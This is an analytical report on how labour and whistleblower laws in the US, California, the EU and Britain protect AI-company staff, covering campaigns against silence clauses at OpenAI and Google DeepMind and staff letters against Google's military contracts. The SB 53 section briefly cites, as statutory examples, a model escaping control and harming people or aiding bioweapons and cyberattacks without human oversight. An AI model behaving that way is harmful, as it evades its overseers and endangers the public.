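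The Board's majority has begun to reverse precedent. Its first reversal, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, removed tests that had given employees some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. UE's *Labor Board Set to Overturn Pro-Worker Decisions* (2026), an article by a union, cites a count of 28 decisions that Republican members had marked for another look, on subjects including employee speech and who counts as an employee. But the core of section 7 remains in force. In a June decision summarised by the NLRB (2026), in which Republican members took part, the Board held that a dental practice had broken the law by dismissing an employee for concerted activity.

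Some employees have lost access to the Board altogether. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers after they circulated an open letter criticising its chief executive, Elon Musk. The Board's prosecutors issued a complaint in 2024, but the Board dropped the case in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* (2026) reports. The Board relied on an opinion from the National Mediation Board, which handles labour relations at railways and airlines, that SpaceX fell under that agency's jurisdiction instead, so the engineers did not get a ruling on their letter.

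### Amazon and its climate group

Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa were designers at Amazon who belonged to a staff group that wanted the company to cut its carbon emissions. Nexus Media News reports that 8,700 colleagues eventually signed on. After Amazon tightened its rules on public criticism and threatened to dismiss several members, about 400 employees deliberately broke the rules together in public. In April 2020, Amazon dismissed Cunningham and Costa, who made up about 0.5% of the 400 but were the group's two best-known organisers.

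By then they had also taken up the complaints of Amazon's warehouse workers, who feared catching COVID-19. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021) describes a memo by the Board's lawyers about the events. The two women had collected signatures for a warehouse petition and criticised warehouse conditions on Twitter. Their group then invited thousands of employees to an online meeting about those conditions, and Amazon dismissed the pair 90 minutes later. The company said they had repeatedly broken its policies on outside communications and soliciting colleagues.

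The lawyers could check this explanation in a way that outsiders could not in the disputes at OpenAI and Google. Amazon admitted that it had no comparable dismissals. It had also tolerated other staff who spoke publicly about the climate, and others who solicited colleagues for Girl Scout cookies and Black Lives Matter. The lawyers concluded that Amazon wanted to break up an alliance between its office and warehouse staff.

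The Board's prosecutors found the dismissals illegal and planned to file a complaint unless Amazon settled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon violated law in firing employee activists, NLRB says* (2021). Many headlines in April 2021 wrongly attributed the finding to the Board itself. Amazon settled that September, about 17 months after the dismissals, and admitted no liability. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Reaches Private Settlement With Workers Who Criticized Warehouse Conditions* (2021), the two women said Amazon would pay their lost wages and post a notice telling staff nationwide that it can't fire people for organising. They did not mention getting their jobs back.

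The case was therefore a partial success for protection, and it left the question about public dangers open. The Board's lawyers wrote that they did not need to decide whether section 7 covered the climate campaign, because the support for warehouse workers was enough. If Cunningham and Costa had campaigned only about carbon emissions, they might have received nothing.

In late November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees, from supermarket cashiers to IT support technicians, anonymously signed a letter about the company's AI plans (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). They made up less than 0.1% of Amazon's 1.53 million employees. They accused Amazon of abandoning its climate goals to build AI, using AI to justify cutting jobs, and helping to build a surveillance state. They asked for a say in how the company uses AI, a plan to run every data centre on renewable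 energy, and a pledge to keep its AI out of violence, surveillance and mass deportation. Amazon called the climate accusation "categorically false" and pointed to its investments in carbon-free energy.

Section 7 plainly covers the complaints about job cuts and workloads. The demands on surveillance and deportation look more like the bus drivers' letters about children. Staying unnamed protected the signers in practice because Amazon could not tell whom to punish. But to prove retaliation, an employee generally has to show that the employer knew or suspected what she had done. If a manager privately worked out who had signed, a signer might struggle to prove that the manager knew.

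### California's SB 53

Whistleblower law covers dangers to the public, within limits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for companies that train the largest AI models. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection, both limited to employees whose contracts come under California law. Any of these employees can report that the company has broken the law, including SB 53's own rules. Those rules require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so employees can report a developer that ignores its framework.

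Only "covered employees" have the further right to report a danger when nobody has broken the law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. A biosecurity tester qualifies, but an engineer who makes the model run faster probably doesn't, even if she sees the tester's results every day.

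The danger must also meet the definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, which requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot that worsened the mental illness of thousands of users one at a time would not count, because there would be no single incident.

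A covered employee can take such a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list. This part of SB 53 would therefore not have protected Tomek Korbak's contact with METR about the Hugging Face incident, although it could have protected him if he had raised the same concern with his manager.

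Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously, and must send the reporter an update every month. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the reporter accuses. These rules ensure that the reporter hears back and that directors can't later claim they weren't told, but don't require anyone to delay a release.

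SB 53 is most helpful on motive, the hardest thing to prove in the disputes at OpenAI and Google. The employee need only show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A company that had ignored the same breach of policy by other staff would find that difficult. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, think the protections fall short as written, but that the state could do a lot to fix this through its interpretation of them. The meaning of "responsible for" in the definition of covered employees would be a sensible place to start.

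### The federal bill, Europe and Britain

A bill in Congress would protect more people. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect contractors as well as employees, whether or not they work on risk. It would cover reports of security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, says 22 groups have endorsed the bill, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed in June 2026 that it had not moved since the Senate sent it to committee the day it was introduced.

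In the European Union, the AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to people who report breaches of the Act from August 2026. The directive protects current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, among others. Reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. Once they show that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another reason for the harm. The directive covers breaches of law, not lawful dangers, but a truly reckless release would probably break the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

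Britain is outside the directive and has its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. It protects workers who report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or, most usefully here, a danger to the health or safety of any individual. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these and that reporting it is in the public interest. A danger can qualify even if nobody has broken the law and only one person is at risk. A report to the employer qualifies easily, but a report to the press must meet much stricter conditions.

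All four laws are written for individuals. A group can report together, but each member has to qualify.

| Law | Several people reporting together | Unions and staff representatives |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Each signer qualifies or fails according to her own job and belief | A union is not a listed recipient and cannot report in its own name; a representative who is a covered employee can |
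| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Each signer would have her own claim | The bill gives unions no separate role |
| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Each reporter has protection, and so do colleagues who might suffer retaliation because of her | Representatives have protection when they report as workers and when they advise a reporter |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Each worker has her own claim | A union has no claim of its own; telling a union official counts as telling the employer only if the employer's procedure allows it |

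### Five engineers write to their board

Suppose five engineers at a large AI developer write jointly to its board. They say the company's next model gives beginners real help in making a dangerous virus, and they attach the test results. They accept that the release is lawful but call it reckless. Two of them test models for biological risks, and the other three build the product. A week later the company dismisses all five for sharing the results with each other without permission.

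In California, the two testers have a good claim under SB 53. Assessing this risk is their job, a virus could kill far more than 50 people, and the board has authority over them. The test results should give them the reasonable cause they need for their belief. The three product engineers signed the same letter and lost their jobs on the same day, but SB 53 probably doesn't cover them. They could rely on California's general protection for reporting a breach of the law if they hadn't written in the letter that there was no breach. If they had compared the release with the company's published safety framework before signing, found that the company had skipped a test it promised there, and written that down, they could have claimed too.

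Section 7 probably won't fill the gap. The five clearly acted in concert, and a private letter to the board is unlikely to count as disloyal. But they wrote about the public, not themselves, so the company would cite the bus drivers' case. An engineer with the power to hire and fire would have no claim under section 7, whatever the letter was about.

Section 7 may protect a letter about the engineers' dismissal better than it protects the engineers' own letter about the virus. If 200 of their remaining colleagues signed a letter demanding that the company take the five back, they would be protesting about dismissals, which are a working condition. The Board has long protected employees who support a colleague in a dispute with the employer, reasoning that they may need the same support one day. It reaffirmed this in 2023, although Gaskins warns that a more employer-friendly Board could overturn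 the decision.

In London, all five could claim under the Public Interest Disclosure Act. They told their employer about a danger to people's health, and it doesn't matter that the release was lawful or that three of them work on the product. The attached results help because tribunals expect a report to contain facts, and the word "reckless" alone might not be enough. If the report was the main reason for the dismissals, the dismissals were automatically unfair, even for someone hired the month before, and compensation is uncapped. Within seven days of being dismissed, the engineers could also ask a tribunal to order that their pay continue until the full hearing.

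Acting as a group would give the engineers little extra protection in London, because Britain has no general equivalent of section 7 for employees who act together outside a union. British law does protect people who join a union or take part in its activities at an appropriate time, even if the employer does not recognise the union. The engineers' main problem would be the company's stated reason for dismissing them, because British tribunals accept that an employer can sometimes dismiss a person for how she made a report and not for making it. The company would say it had no objection to the warning and dismissed the five for passing the test results around.

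## Staff campaigns against silence clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company. It is broader than a confidentiality clause, which covers only secrets. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality clause can still call her former employer reckless, provided she reveals no secrets. If she has also signed a non-disparagement clause, she may be barred from criticising the company even over facts that are already public.

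Staff campaigned against silence clauses at OpenAI in 2024 and at Google DeepMind in 2026. Each company began to give way within about two weeks of the clause becoming public. In both cases, though, one person had taken a large risk before any group made a public demand.

### What vested equity adds

A company normally has to sue to enforce a silence clause. It must pay lawyers, show that the former employee broke her promise and usually prove that her remarks cost it money. Suing also gives her remarks more publicity. She may therefore reasonably bet that the company won't sue.

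Tying a silence clause to vested equity raises the expected cost of speaking out. Vested shares are pay that an employee has already earned. If the company can cancel them when she refuses to sign, or when she signs and then speaks, she has to sue the company instead of the company having to sue her. Suppose she holds $2 million of vested equity and wants to publish a critical article. If she estimates a 2% chance that the company sues her, at a cost to her of $500,000, the article's expected cost is $10,000. If the company can cancel her equity and is certain to do so, the article costs her $2 million, which is 200 times as much.

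A private company can also make a milder threat, to leave a critic out of its next share sale. Its shares don't trade on an exchange, so former staff can usually sell only in sales the company arranges.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff an exit agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity. It also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, so they couldn't warn colleagues who were thinking of leaving.

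Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left that April without signing, so he was free to say that he had refused. He later told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, and that he had been prepared to lose it.

The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day, according to TechRepublic, Sam Altman wrote that he was "embarrassed" and that the agreement would change. He also said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents containing the threat, some signed by Altman. He may have signed them without reading closely, but the threat was plainly more than a low-level drafting error. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the clause, unless the company had also promised not to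 disparage them. It also removed the clause from its standard exit papers.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only other current employee to sign, and he used his name. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers.

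The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They will provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
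4. They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* reports that the company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. DeepMind did not immediately respond.

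Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for describing very large dangers without connecting them to particular products or decisions. It found one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft first denied this but later confirmed a test in India that the two companies' joint safety board had not approved.

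The criticism describes the letter fairly, but the signers had an excuse, which Platformer also mentions. OpenAI had dropped its ban on former employees criticizing the company but kept its confidentiality rules. A former employee could now call the company reckless, but she still couldn't cite an unpublished test result as evidence. The signers were asking for permission to disclose such information, so they couldn't include it in the letter. They could have said more about what safe development would require, though, since that didn't depend on confidential information.

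### Which principles the companies have adopted

| What the letter asked for | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism about risks | Mostly adopted in May 2024 | Mostly adopted from June 2024 | Adopted in new contracts, but only for the period after someone leaves |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | In part: an anonymous hotline, and a published reporting policy | In part: anonymous reports inside the company | In part: internal channels |
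| Freedom to raise concerns publicly | OpenAI says staff may raise concerns; the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 say it punished them for doing so | In part: a 2024 policy rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly | Not adopted: current staff still appear to face a ban on public criticism |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No known promise | No known promise | No known promise |

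Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In July 2024 it said that these terms conflicted with its mission and that it had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June. It also said it would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Neither Meta nor xAI is known to have accepted the four principles.

California's SB 53 makes part of the second principle compulsory by requiring an anonymous internal channel, but the law generally does not cover DeepMind's researchers in London.

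It isn't surprising that no company has accepted the last principle. The letter doesn't specify who decides that other processes have failed. If the employee decides, a company would be promising in advance not to punish leaks whose contents it can't foresee.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori joined Google DeepMind in London as a research engineer in May 2023 and worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently. In August 2025 she returned from maternity leave and began urging colleagues to oppose Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to let her raise the contract at a team meeting, so she posted news articles about it in internal channels instead. Liguori says the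 company deleted the articles containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. She decided to leave because Google agreed in April 2026 to supply AI for classified US military work.

She officially resigned on 20 October 2026, published an open letter and told the BBC that she was ignoring a clause that barred her for life from criticising Google. She also published the contract. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

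Unlike OpenAI's clause, DeepMind's was in the employment contract. New staff agreed to it when they were hired, when they had little reason to think about how they might leave. Press accounts of the clause mention no threat to equity, so the deterrent was a possible lawsuit by a company worth trillions of dollars.

British law already weakens the clause, because a contract term is void if it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, even after she has left. But a former researcher who says that Google should not sell AI to armies is probably expressing an opinion about lawful business, which the clause forbids and which is not a protected disclosure.

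Liguori's colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of The Washington Post's 3 November report. Some criticised the clause openly, and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. The Post read one of the contracts and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. Google has not disclosed how many people have the clause.

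### What Google has changed

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised Google after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban no longer extended beyond their employment.

The staff also wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts, because a new chief executive or legal department could decide not to honor an executive's assurance. An English court might hold Google to its word if a former employee had relied on it, but she would have to go to court to find out, and the staff had made the request to avoid that. One employee interviewed by the Post doubted that the clause was ever meant for use in court. "If it's not enforceable," the employee said, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers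 Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

Google had not amended the old contracts by 5 November. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that Google was looking to amend them retroactively, but it had not announced any amendment by early December. Deleting the clause would take little more than a letter to each person affected.

Even that would mostly help people who leave. Google has described removing only the ban on criticism after employment, which suggests that current staff still can't criticise it publicly and that a researcher who wants to stay and warn the public about a model has gained very little.

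### The group, the press and the first person to speak

The Right to Warn letter could not have caused OpenAI's retreat from its silence clauses, because Altman announced it seventeen days before the letter. Kokotajlo's refusal, the documents that reached Vox and the resulting embarrassment explain it much better. Many employees may have complained to managers that week, but there is little about this in the published record. Anthropic says it began its own clean-up three days before the letter.

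The letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to bring the clause back, and it responded to a scandal about one company's paperwork with demands for the whole industry. It did not persuade Google, whose London staff were still finding lifetime clauses in their contracts more than two years after the letter asked for an end to them. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests at New York University, told TechRepublic in 2024 that such letters "don't amount to much" without support from the public and the press, and she seems to have been right about the first principle, at least.

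The DeepMind staff probably contributed more than Liguori. Her disclosure came first, and without it her colleagues might never have reread their contracts. Steinhorn credits Liguori's campaigning for the possible change to old contracts. But Google could have dismissed her as one angry former employee, and that became harder once dozens of current staff were complaining too. The executive gave the assurance to those staff, and they were the ones pressing Google to amend the contracts they had already signed. Google was also facing a union vote at the same office, and employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have softened its attitude to the organisers.

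The change for new hires is harder to attribute. Google called it recent but gave no date. If it came before Liguori resigned, neither she nor her colleagues caused it.

No reprisals against the DeepMind staff who joined the discussion are publicly known, and Google is not known to have sued Liguori. None of the thirteen signers of the 2024 letter is known to have suffered for it either, but eight had already left their companies and four of the other five were anonymous. Kokotajlo and Liguori took the greatest risks, and they did so largely alone.

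### Why companies give way on this demand

The demand concerns one sentence in a document, so staff can easily check whether the company has met it. A company could much more easily appear to keep a promise to take safety more seriously without changing what it does.

Deleting the clause is also a small concession, since it delays no product, loses no customer, and leaves in place the confidentiality terms that protect the company's secrets. The clause was worth little to OpenAI and Google if, as both said, they did not use it. Refusing to delete it would have been embarrassing, because AI developers tell the public that they welcome debate about safety. A company would struggle to explain why its own safety researchers should never be allowed to criticise it, whereas it can defend a military contract on its merits.

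Liguori's case offers a rough comparison, since she made both kinds of demand of the same employer. Google made a concession on the clause within about two weeks. It had made no comparable concession on Project Nimbus or its Pentagon agreement, which were her reasons for leaving and would have cost Google much more to give up. Two campaigns are limited evidence, however, and the press is more likely to notice a campaign that wins something.

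Some companies refuse to give up their silence clauses. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, now Meta, published a memoir in 2025 with serious allegations about the company. Meta disputes the book and used a non-disparagement clause in her severance agreement to obtain an arbitrator's order that stopped her promoting it. Meta had a lot to lose by giving way, because the criticism was already in print and selling well. Wynn-Williams also had no visible group of current employees supporting her.

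In a lecture in London in November 2026, Wynn-Williams called for a ban on such agreements, saying that people inside AI companies need to be able to raise the alarm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised that week to let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak to anyone they like, whatever they have signed. She wanted the change to cover existing agreements. The change as announced would not help a DeepMind researcher whose complaint is about what a model can do.

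## Staff letters against military contracts at Google, 2018 to 2026

Google employees signed mass letters in 2018 and 2026 urging the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep its AI out of a Pentagon project. Google gave way about two months after the first letter became public, but in 2026 it signed the contract on the day the second letter became public. The two campaigns make a fairer comparison than protests at different companies because the employer, chief executive and demand were much the same, although much else had changed.

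### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse surveillance drone footage, partly to help choose targets. Roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in it and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The petition reached the press in early April 2018, and management at first defended the work. At a meeting on 1 June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She reportedly added that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is good evidence that the protest influenced the decision.

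A week later Google published principles for its use of AI. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, quotes the two promises that mattered most to the protesters: Google would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the principles as one reason.

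Google kept working on Maven until the contract ended. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the drone analysis (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The staff changed what Google did but probably had little effect on the Pentagon's capabilities.

### The 2018 walkout and its organisers

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 employees by the organisers' count, roughly a fifth of the staff, walked out of Google offices around the world. They were protesting about sexual harassment, not AI, after *The New York Times* reported that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of misconduct, which he denied. A week later Google stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court, and in 2019 it extended the change to other disputes.

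Two of the seven best-known organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues in April 2019 that Google had retaliated against them. Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said her managers told her she would be demoted and lose half her team. She said that when she complained to human resources, the company told her to take medical leave although she wasn't ill. Google reversed the demotion after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker, who had also helped to organise the Maven protest, said Google told her she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at the AI Now Institute, a research centre she had co-founded.

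Google denied retaliating against either woman. It reversed Stapleton's demotion, which suggests that it had no pressing business reason to demote her, but companies sometimes reverse decisions to avoid lawsuits they expect to win. Both women had left Google by the end of July 2019.

### Project Nimbus and the end of the weapons pledge

On 16 April 2024, employees opposed to Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. In Sunnyvale, they sat in the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine protesters after several hours. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week. The protest group, No Tech for Apartheid, put the total at about 50 and said some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that each of them took part in disruption inside its buildings.

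The dismissed staff complained to the National Labor Relations Board that the protest had concerned their working conditions. No ruling or settlement is publicly known. They faced the same difficulty as the school bus drivers who wrote only about children's safety, because the contract mainly affected people outside the company. Their method of protest was also a difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in 1939 that an employer could dismiss workers for seizing its plant in a sit-down strike. The Board has sometimes protected short, peaceful stoppages on an employer's premises, but occupying an executive's office for most of a day is hard to fit into that exception.

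A month after the sit-ins, about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts, but Google kept them. The signatories made up about 5% of DeepMind's staff, according to Nover's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They complained in part that their work had reached armies indirectly. TIME reported that Google had bundled DeepMind's technology into its cloud software and sold it to customers including Israel's defence ministry.

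On 4 February 2025 Google removed the promises on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, six years and eight months after making them. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, but Turner says Hassabis later told staff that nothing about the principles had changed. Because the promises were company policy and not a contract, Google could withdraw them without anyone's consent, and the employees who had won them could not enforce them.

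### The letters backing Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had previously used only against foreign companies.

Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with a joint open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the signers accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy they said would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers checked that signers worked at the companies but let them stay anonymous.

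By the evening of 26 February, the letter had just over 200 signatures. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and about half the signers gave their names. By 10 March, the total was close to 900.

The letter failed in its main aim almost at once. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Sam Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The letter may have contributed to that, but so may a customer boycott and the resignation of Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work.

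Google researchers also wrote privately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* cites a report of more than 100 signers. Alex Turner, the DeepMind research scientist who wrote the petition, says about 250 people from DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two.

On 9 March Dean and more than 30 other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the designation. No public evidence shows that the brief influenced the judges. In August a federal judge in California ruled the designation unlawful (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule (Huamani, *Federal court says US government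 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

The brief added to Pentagon officials' doubts about Google, according to a former official in a March *New York Times* article that Turner quotes. The officials remembered Maven and worried that the company might sign and then pull out again. Google signed two months after OpenAI, but the article doesn't establish that these doubts caused the delay.

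### The classified deal

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse any classified military work. Over 20 of them were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so the signers argued that Google couldn't see what the military did with its models and would have to rely on the Pentagon's account, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

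Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amends an existing contract and allows the models to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). It states that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them said Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. By contrast, OpenAI's contract seemed to contain at least some binding limit on surveillance.

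Turner had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-member review body, with two members from Google Cloud. The body could have delayed a contract by up to ten days. Management could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose this to AI staff in a yearly report. Turner says Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff assess the proposal, but that they never gave him an assessment. He also says that Google never announced the deal internally and that he learned of it from a group chat.

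### Why 2018 and 2026 ended differently

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | About 4,000 | Over 600, then about 1,000 by early May |
| Share of Alphabet's staff | Nearly 5% | About 0.3%, then 0.5% |
| Resignations | About a dozen before Google's decision | The known ones came after Google had signed |
| Value | Reportedly $9 million at first, with hopes of far more | Part of a Pentagon relationship worth up to $200 million |
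| Rivals | Few had faced a similar staff revolt | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
| Cost of refusing | Lost business | Lost business and possible blacklisting |

The contract's direct value does little to explain why Google would want it. Reuters reports that the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Google and other AI developers were worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is less than 0.06% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, which was about $350 billion. A blacklisting could have cost Google far more, because it might have put off other customers too.

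That makes political pressure a strong candidate explanation, but it didn't make refusal impossible, since Anthropic refused under the same pressure. Google itself stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, according to Turner. However, Anthropic's leaders had set their own limits, whereas Google's staff were trying to impose limits on leaders who had deleted theirs a year earlier. We therefore can't infer from Anthropic's refusal whether Pichai would have listened to his staff if the Pentagon had made no threats.

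The share of staff who signed fell by about 90% from 2018. To match the 2018 share, the letter would have needed more than 9,000 names. Some staff may have declined to sign partly because this letter seemed less likely to succeed. Google had also made it harder to collect names. An engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later shut many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner understood that Google disapproved of organising in large channels, so he posted about the Pentagon in one, noted who reacted with a heart, and wrote to them privately. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that some colleagues still hadn't heard of the letter.

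The job market is a less convincing explanation for DeepMind than for the rest of Google. Layoffs have made ordinary engineers easier to replace, but AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of leading researchers. Turner thought Google could ignore 100 departing engineers but not Dean, who helped lead its work on Gemini, the company's main AI model. Turner says several senior employees had signalled that they would join Dean if he took a stand with Pichai. Dean left that summer, but there is no public evidence that he had threatened to leave or that his departure was connected to the deal.

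Threatening to resign might therefore still have worked if the right people had done it before the deal. Turner left after it. A Google director quit in June over the military contracts (Collins 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*), and the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. These departures could make Google more cautious about its next contract, but they came too late to affect this one. In 2018, employees resigned while management was still deciding whether to renew.

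The evidence therefore counts against the explanations that Google needed the money or that its researchers no longer objected. It does not show how much the threat of blacklisting mattered compared with the rivals' deals, the closed forums or the weaker job market, because all of these had weakened the staff's position by 2026. The effect of management's experience is particularly hard to isolate. Google had learned from Maven how to contain a protest, but Maven had also made the Pentagon distrust Google, which gave the company a reason to show that it would not back out again. Internal records of how Pichai weighed these risks would help separate the causes, as would the outcome of a similar staff letter at a company whose government was not threatening to punish refusal.

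### Signing, organising and occupying an office

None of the thousands of people who signed these letters is known to have lost their job for signing, though some may have missed a promotion without learning why. About half the early signers of the joint letter were anonymous, but colleagues could see who had signed the Maven petition, and it still led to no known dismissals.

Organisers had more reason to fear retaliation. Stapleton and Whittaker, the best-known of the roughly 20,000 walkout participants to report it, were among the few whom management could easily identify as leaders. A year after the walkout, Google dismissed four employees, some of whom had organised against its work for the US border agency. Google accused them of breaking data security rules, and the Labor Board's prosecutors later brought a case against the company. Turner, however, organised the petition to Dean and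 publicly called the Pentagon deal "shameful" while still at Google, and he left by choice.

Disrupting events and occupying offices carried by far the highest risk of dismissal. In March 2024 Google dismissed an engineer who had shouted during a speech by the head of its Israeli business, and it dismissed about 50 people after the sit-ins. The DeepMind letter, written the month after the sit-ins, also objected to Google's military work, including its dealings with Israel, but the company is not known to have dismissed any of the letter's 200 signers. This suggests that the form of the protest mattered more than its subject. Google could defend dismissing someone for occupying an office without defending Project Nimbus.

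After Google announced the Pentagon deal, Liguori quietly withheld her work by taking sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Her absence alone put little pressure on Google. A week after the deal, DeepMind's UK staff launched a union drive, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*.

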